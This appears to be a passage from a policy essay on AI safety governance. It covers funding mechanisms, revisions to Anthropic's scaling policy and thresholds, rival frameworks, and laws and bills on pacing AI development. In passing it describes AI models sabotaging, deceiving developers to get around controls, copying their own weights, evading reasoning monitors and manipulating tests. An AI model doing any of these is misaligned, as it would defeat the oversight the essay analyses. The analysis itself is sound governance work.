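and the funder can expect to spend about £820,000. A grantmaker who could pick out the four strong teams would get the same 68% for £800,000 in grants. The prize is therefore worth most to a funder that can't tell good teams from bad ones.

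With a prize, each strong team in the example needs £200,000 before it starts and has only a 17% chance of being paid. A large company can take that risk, but most academics and small non-profits can't. If only one of the four strong teams could raise the money, the chance of success would fall to 25%.

Good grantmakers are scarce, which makes backing people harder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for recruits to Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers who can vet the opportunities. Contests don't entirely avoid this problem, because they still require a lot of reading unless a computer can score the entries. Somebody had to read ARC's 197 proposals, and a similar contest today would probably attract many more, since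 AI can write a plausible entry in minutes.

The best argument for backing people is that the most valuable result may be one that nobody knew to ask for. Some evidence for this comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long-term support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants for defined projects. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and seemed more willing to explore new subjects. But the institute chose its scientists carefully and funded them well, so it's hard to be sure how much the freedom contributed.

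A funder can also reward results without describing them in advance. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards for research already done on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction, after giving out $27,000 in July. Researchers can't game criteria that haven't been set, and a surprising discovery can win. But researchers will work towards such a prize only if they expect it to continue and trust the judge's taste. Harms, who chose the winners alone, hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large, but concedes that they are more ad hoc for now.

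For alignment, I would expect the choice to depend mostly on how much the funder already knows about the result it wants.

A funder knows very little about work on how unwanted goals arise by accident. Long grants to good researchers suit this work, with a panel reviewing it after a few years. Any interim milestones should cover only whether the team did the work and reported it honestly, including the failures.

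Prizes fit problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an algorithm with a measurable error or proving a precisely stated theorem. Prizes have become more attractive because AI can now do much of the searching, so more people can afford to enter. Before the contest opens, the funder should publish the limit on attempts, the computing budget and any requirement that people understand the solution.

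Staged grants with negotiated milestones suit things that people already know how to build but that take time and money. A large set of test models with planted objectives is a good example. The funder could pay for a design, then for a few trial models that an outside team has checked, and then for the full set. If the trial models are too easy to audit, the funder and grantee can change the design before most of the money is spent.

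A purchase commitment makes sense only once somebody has a working prototype and the remaining difficulty is getting developers to adopt it. An auditing tool that had already found accidental faults in several companies' models might qualify. If nobody yet knows how to make the tool, the funder would have to guess what to put in the product profile, and could then have to buy something that meets the profile but doesn't help.

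## How have AI developers written thresholds into their own safety policies?

A developer that puts a milestone in its own safety policy chooses the test, judges the result and bears the consequences of failing. Most of these policies consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, then the developer will have certain safeguards in place or will delay. Alignment is usually part of the "then", as something the developer must show before it continues.

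Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment, published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy is the most useful to study because the company has revised it eight times and recorded its reasons. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

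### Fixed tests and why Anthropic gave them up

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability to required safeguards. Much of it was written as rules. For example, a model that averaged 50% success on a listed set of autonomous tasks would need the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had to repeat its tests at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

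After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others it considered better. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and the late tests probably did no harm. The missing margin was more serious, because the company had promised a number that nobody knew how to calculate reliably. But outsiders can understand all four failures because the policy was specific enough to show when the company had broken it. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly, with a suitable margin", the company might have acted the same way without any recorded lapses.

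Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for board approval beforehand to be practical. Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

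This moved the policy a long way from rules towards standards, but the policy remained formally just as binding. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic came closest to a binding alignment milestone in these middle versions. From March 2025, a model crossed the threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. Once a model crossed this capability threshold, Anthropic had to meet a standard about alignment by writing an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

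Even deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold required a lot of judgement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which removed the threshold.

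### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The more demanding requirements became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't meet them. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its earlier promise was time-inconsistent because Anthropic would have had the strongest reason to break it just when it applied.

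The recommendation on misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the danger is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably need several kinds of support, including limits on what models can access inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

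Anthropic says it left the wording open because it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that, with such wording, one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether its own assessment is adequate.

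In its first Risk Report, of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed about the level of risk but found that the report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic would therefore have met a requirement that the risk be low, but METR's review suggests that it would not have met a requirement for a strong argument. A drafter should say which is required, because a weak argument for a true conclusion may be harmless now but dangerous a year later.

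Anthropic made most of its move from rules to standards in 2024. The larger change came with Version 3.0 in 2026, when the standards stopped binding the company unconditionally. Precise wording would not have prevented this, because a company can drop a rule like "18 of 20" from its own policy as easily as a standard like "a strong argument".

### A number inside a judgement

The threshold for automated AI research is the most carefully worded one in the policy, and Anthropic has had great trouble with it.

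| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Makes clear that the doubling is in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
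| 3.4, July 2026 | Makes clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be much slower without AI |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research, in a way that seems likely to lead progress to accelerate further.

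The meaning of "double" was ambiguous until April. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

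This takes far more than doubling the researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Speeding up the discovery of better algorithms by a factor of s then requires s² times as much labour. For s = 3, that is nine times as much. Doubling the labour would speed up algorithmic progress by √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress in Anthropic's example by only

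(1 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.2

So a threshold defined by researchers' productivity could be met when AI capabilities were improving only about 20% faster, but the intended threshold requires them to improve twice as fast. Cotra estimates that sustaining a doubling by late 2026 may take about ten times the labour, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

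The rest of the threshold relies on judgement. Someone has to decide how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The word "plausible" means Anthropic only has to show that automation may well have caused the doubling. This is sensible for an early warning, since strict proof might arrive after the danger. The word "expect" similarly lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before it has measured the acceleration.

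### How Anthropic applied it

In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's second Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

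Under a pure rule, a figure of 1.97 would clearly have fallen short of the threshold of 2, but that result would have been nearly meaningless. METR later estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With a range that wide centred on the threshold, the true figure is about as likely to be above it as below.

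METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

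Early that November, Anthropic told potential investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later Anthropic said the same in an amended prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that this judgment is compatible with the filing.

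However, the drafting has a gap. Several of Anthropic's duties depend on whether it has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has met this threshold. For example, it must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. But the second way of meeting the threshold concerns the speed of progress, which is not a property of any one model. Anthropic could declare that progress has met the threshold while maintaining that none of its models has. The policy should specify which duties start in that case.

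The timing of the amendments also shows why outsiders find a self-written threshold hard to trust. Anthropic narrowed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered, when its private estimate was just below the threshold. It had a good reason, since the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, which steady progress doesn't do. It also declared the threshold met four months later, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid it. But a developer that can amend a threshold it is close to crossing will always be suspected of trying to avoid it, whereas an outside body could have made the same amendment without raising that suspicion.

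### The alignment goals in Anthropic's Roadmap

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not as hard commitments.

The Roadmap had one alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and values it wants Claude models to have. The goal had several parts, which Anthropic aimed to complete by 1 October 2026. The results below are from Anthropic's own log for 19 October.

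| Part of the goal | Rule or standard? | Result, as graded by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | A rule, after Anthropic set a limit of 90 days | Met, and still in force |
| Run systematic oversight of the training data | Standard | Tried on a sample, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and no longer run routinely |
| Assess whether Claude's behaviour fits the spirit of the constitution | Standard | Met, with results reported for every model assessed |
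| Use interpretability research in those assessments | Standard | Met, with such evidence in all recent system cards |
| Check the methods on intentionally misaligned models | Standard | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it reflects on which goals are most effective for alignment. It kept only the promise to update the constitution. In July it had also changed the 90-day limit to start when it deploys a model trained on an update to the constitution, rather than when it makes the update internally.

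No part of the goal required Claude to be aligned to any stated degree. The assessments had to take place and Anthropic had to publish the findings, but it could have met the goal even if the findings were bad. The goal resembled a grant milestone for delivering a dataset and, like the terms of Resolution's grant, avoided rewarding favourable findings. But since October the Roadmap has had no dated goal for progress in alignment, or even for work on it, while Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

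Anthropic's other goals were easier to grade. One was to build an internal method for getting around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and for that method to work at least as well as its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original test, a standard under which the company would report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. Anthropic later compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters, making 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other, and it took a day or two where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic marked the goal complete almost three months early.

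The result is impressive, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that the result was enough. If it had named the 24 pairs and the required number of wins in February, anyone who saw the results could have judged whether it had met the goal. Anthropic might not have been able to do this, because some of the filters may not have existed yet.

In May Anthropic also postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, to free resources for other security work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of that phase, although it had mostly set aside the matching physical security controls. It met a goal to write an internal report on data retention and then decided not to set another goal on the subject. A new goal, due on 15 January 2027, would be difficult to fail because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing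 proposals for governments on the pace of AI development or by explaining why it has decided not to.

Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. Whether it has kept that promise is a matter of judgement. It gave other reasons for retiring the alignment goal, and it volunteered that some of the work had fallen short, which a company mainly concerned with its image might have left out.

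### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's policy has always let the company loosen its restrictions in response to competitors. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.4 reverses the default, and Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, in which case Anthropic must match their safety. Neither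 promise applies if even one close competitor can't make such an argument.

As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't adopt them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. This makes a large difference when evidence is scarce. Suppose that rivals have adequate safeguards half the time, and that Anthropic can find clear evidence about them, one way or the other, in 40% of cases. Under the old arrangement, it would keep the strong safeguards unless it had clear evidence that rivals lacked them:

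1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of cases

Under the new one, leaving aside cases where it has a clear lead, it would need clear evidence that rivals had them:

0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases

The figures are invented, and Anthropic says it might pause in other situations too. But they illustrate why the drafter of a threshold should decide which side loses when nobody can tell whether it has been met.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar exceptions into their frameworks in 2025. Their thresholds and the Anthropic policy of July 2026 compare as follows.

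| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top threshold for AI research | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, or AI able to replace the research staff | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI able to automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at similar cost |
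| What it asks about misalignment | A strong argument that models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, as a recommendation to the industry | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, for example evidence that the model follows human values in new situations | Safety reviews tied to the thresholds for AI research, and an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control |
| If rivals don't comply | The stronger duties mostly don't apply | May lower its requirements, after confirming and publicly admitting the change | May not adopt some measures unless others do |

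None of the three developers has set a measured level of alignment that a model must reach. In all three policies, a capability triggers the duty, and people inside the company judge whether the case about alignment is good enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had the firmest consequence. If a model reached the "critical" level in research, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The trigger was correspondingly high, since a fivefold speed-up is much further away than a twofold one. OpenAI also put more conditions on the exception that let it relax its safeguards in response to a rival. It had to be satisfied that the rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are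 standards that OpenAI would apply itself, but it would have to announce its decision, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework went furthest in trying to define a warning level for misalignment itself. A model would reach this level when it was aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. But this level, too, is defined by capability rather than alignment. The company suggested automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning, and acknowledged that it would need other methods once a model could evade such monitoring.

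### Can a developer bind itself?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have hurt the company far more than publishing a candid report. But they had doubted it would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and used the exception for rivals, it would have had a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. They conclude that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it would not have kept.

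Anthropic also argued for the change by pointing out that hard thresholds had given it a reason not to declare them crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Its announcement in November 2026 that it had met its most serious threshold offers some support for this argument, because the consequences by then were much lighter than a pause. But Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus, and American companies can be liable for misleading investors in those, so it's hard to know whether the lighter consequences or the fear of lawsuits had more effect.

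One remedy is to soften the consequences of an honest declaration. The other is to have someone other than the developer do the measuring, which would make a dishonest declaration more likely to fail and allow the consequences to stay severe. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could do this if its policy gave their findings any automatic effect, which it currently doesn't.

There is also evidence that a hard threshold can work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated much stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company says the policy got many teams to finish those protections in time. It hopes the Roadmap will have the same effect, but missing a Roadmap goal doesn't stop a release.

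Williams and Freund mainly criticise the new system for letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Anthropic replied in the policy that no well-established organisations existed to do comprehensive reviews. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them. The company has since moved some way in that direction. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to demand an outside review, although Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not do so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Anthropic could veto publication for the misalignment part but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk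 Report*.

A simple rule makes compliance easy to check, but self-grading can still fail if no one carries out the check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anyone could have recognised the problem by checking whether the filters were on, but Anthropic had not noticed it when it wrote its February report, and later had to downgrade the verdict it had given itself.

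In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed scoring of these policies so far. They based their 65 criteria on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The 12 companies' policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

 

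Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or what level of capability would make them pause development. Those criteria favour rules, so a company that deliberately chose standards would lose marks. Someone who thinks nobody can yet put a meaningful number on the risk from misalignment will therefore give the scores less weight. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company could raise its score by adding a precise promise to pause that it had no intention of keeping. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

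## Should the law wait for proof of alignment or set fixed limits?

A developer can change the thresholds in its own safety policy but not those in a statute. Legislators who want to tie AI development to alignment could forbid the next step until a developer has shown that its system is aligned, and appoint somebody to judge the evidence. Or they could limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company uses for research, whether or not its systems are aligned. The laws passed so far take neither approach and mostly require developers to explain how they will manage the danger and then follow their plans.

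### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but companies that don't sign it must show this by other means. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The Code lists misalignment as a possible cause.

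Each signatory defines its own tiers of risk, which must be measurable, and may proceed with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. "Acceptable" is a standard, and the Code in effect requires each company to turn it into its own rules. The EU's AI Office receives a report on the model and can challenge the company's conclusion. The plainest rules in the Code concern incidents. For example, if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of the company's computers, the company must report this within five days of finding out.

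California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers. The definition covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. The law sets no maximum level of risk, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

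This gives developers a reason to write standards. A lapse like Anthropic's late round of tests could now break the law, but only if the company's framework had set a deadline.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, including a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deadline is a rule, but the duty to report deception applies only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does.

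New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that New York's legislature first passed also barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have decided afterwards that a developer should not have deployed a model. The state dropped that ban when it brought the Act into line with California's law. Both laws cover a company's internal use of its models, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out.

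Negligence law applies alongside any AI statute. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a company that fails to take reasonable care should be liable for the resulting harm, even if it has complied with every AI statute. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. A court can consider everything the developer knew, which is the usual strength of a standard. But it can award damages only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

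### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Its principles are standards in the legal sense. The paper advises governments to begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. It recommends then making the requirements more rule-like over time.

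The advice depends on seven stated assumptions. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast. Many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Developers can also cope with uncertain requirements. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if people dispute these assumptions.

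Anthropic's experience supports starting with principles, since the company gave up its fixed tests after about a year. A legislature that had copied those tests into law would probably not have managed to amend the law before the tests went out of date.

However, governments followed only part of the advice. California and New York required disclosure rather than adopting a principle that models must be safe, and close oversight came late. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic had supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, had already argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient.

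The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can tell whether a company's practices are adequate. METR had far better access to Anthropic than most regulators would, but its estimates didn't establish whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research. If a well-informed assessor can't determine that, a requirement to be "safe and secure" gives a regulator little to enforce.

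Schuett and colleagues also expected the law to move towards rules over time. In autumn 2026 some researchers began to demand rules because knowledge of alignment was maturing too slowly to wait for it. These rules covered computing power and dates, which people can measure without understanding alignment.

### What the American bills would require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who must provide evidence and what it must show.

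The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. The version Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would not have to prove anything about alignment before continuing, and the government could stop a model only if it found the model dangerous.

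Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse that burden by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If the regulator couldn't decide, the developer couldn't release the model. But approval would come only after training, when a regulator may find it hardest to refuse.

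The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the government to show that its new regulator was ready before the Act's pause could end, but it would not require any developer to show that a model was aligned.

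A bill also has to specify what happens if the evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. If five developers each submitted six models a year and CAISI could finish only 20 evaluations a year, ten models would be released without a finished evaluation, however good the test was. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, by contrast, the company could not load fuel until the regulator had decided.

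### The case for risk assessment

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Most of the debate since then has been about what should determine the pace.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

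In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, including those from misalignment, each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

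*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's preferred mechanism for setting the pace, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The capability threshold could be a rule, but the condition for going past it is a standard, because someone has to decide how much improvement in alignment corresponds to a given gain in capability.

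Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also prefers a regime built on risk assessment. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that he would rather slow development by blocking the internal use of new models than by moving computing power away from research. Internal use matters because the first important use of a new model is often to help build the next one.

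These proposals need trustworthy assessors. The law Anthropic proposed in June would require each developer to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. This is closer to the Gujarat reforms than Anthropic's arrangement with its embedded evaluators is.

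### The case against waiting for proof

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement of alignment. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the group's main objections to waiting for proof of alignment.

The most basic problem with waiting for proof of alignment is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with the assessors' approval. A regulator could also favour one company over another, and nobody could prove it.

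Westover thinks even a perfect test of each model would leave gaps. Thieves could steal the research behind an unreleased model. A test that blocks only dangerous models also slows nobody until the danger is close, which leaves little time to negotiate with other countries. And because a model's misconduct would count against its developer, the developer might avoid giving it the tasks most likely to reveal a problem.

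AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regime, described in *How to pace the US frontier*, is an enforced limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the danger from a company's operations, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike a plain speed limit, this would give developers a reason to choose safer designs and to withdraw a model that misbehaved.

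But the group's example of such a limit shows how much a precise number can conceal. A law might require that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". If three companies each ran a constant 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

The AI Futures Project accepts that this risk is enormous, and proposes the limit only because it guesses that an unrestrained race would carry a higher risk, around 75%. The limit would look like a rule but work as a standard, because nobody can currently tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%.

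In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) makes a distinction that helps clarify the disagreement between three things: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Amodei and Hubinger would base the amount of restraint on evaluations of risk. Westover wants restraint now because those evaluations aren't good enough to rely on.

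### Caps and delays

The group's preferred limit is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its computing power for this capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap, the company would move most of the 64% to serving customers, safety research and safeguards. It could then keep earning money while its capabilities research slowed.

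The alternative is to restrict which models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's second essay includes a milder version, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait.

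Nobody has tried any of these limits long enough to measure the effect, so the estimates come from modelling. Most use the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model independently.

| Limit | Milestone delayed | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement (the "intelligence explosion") | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
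| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

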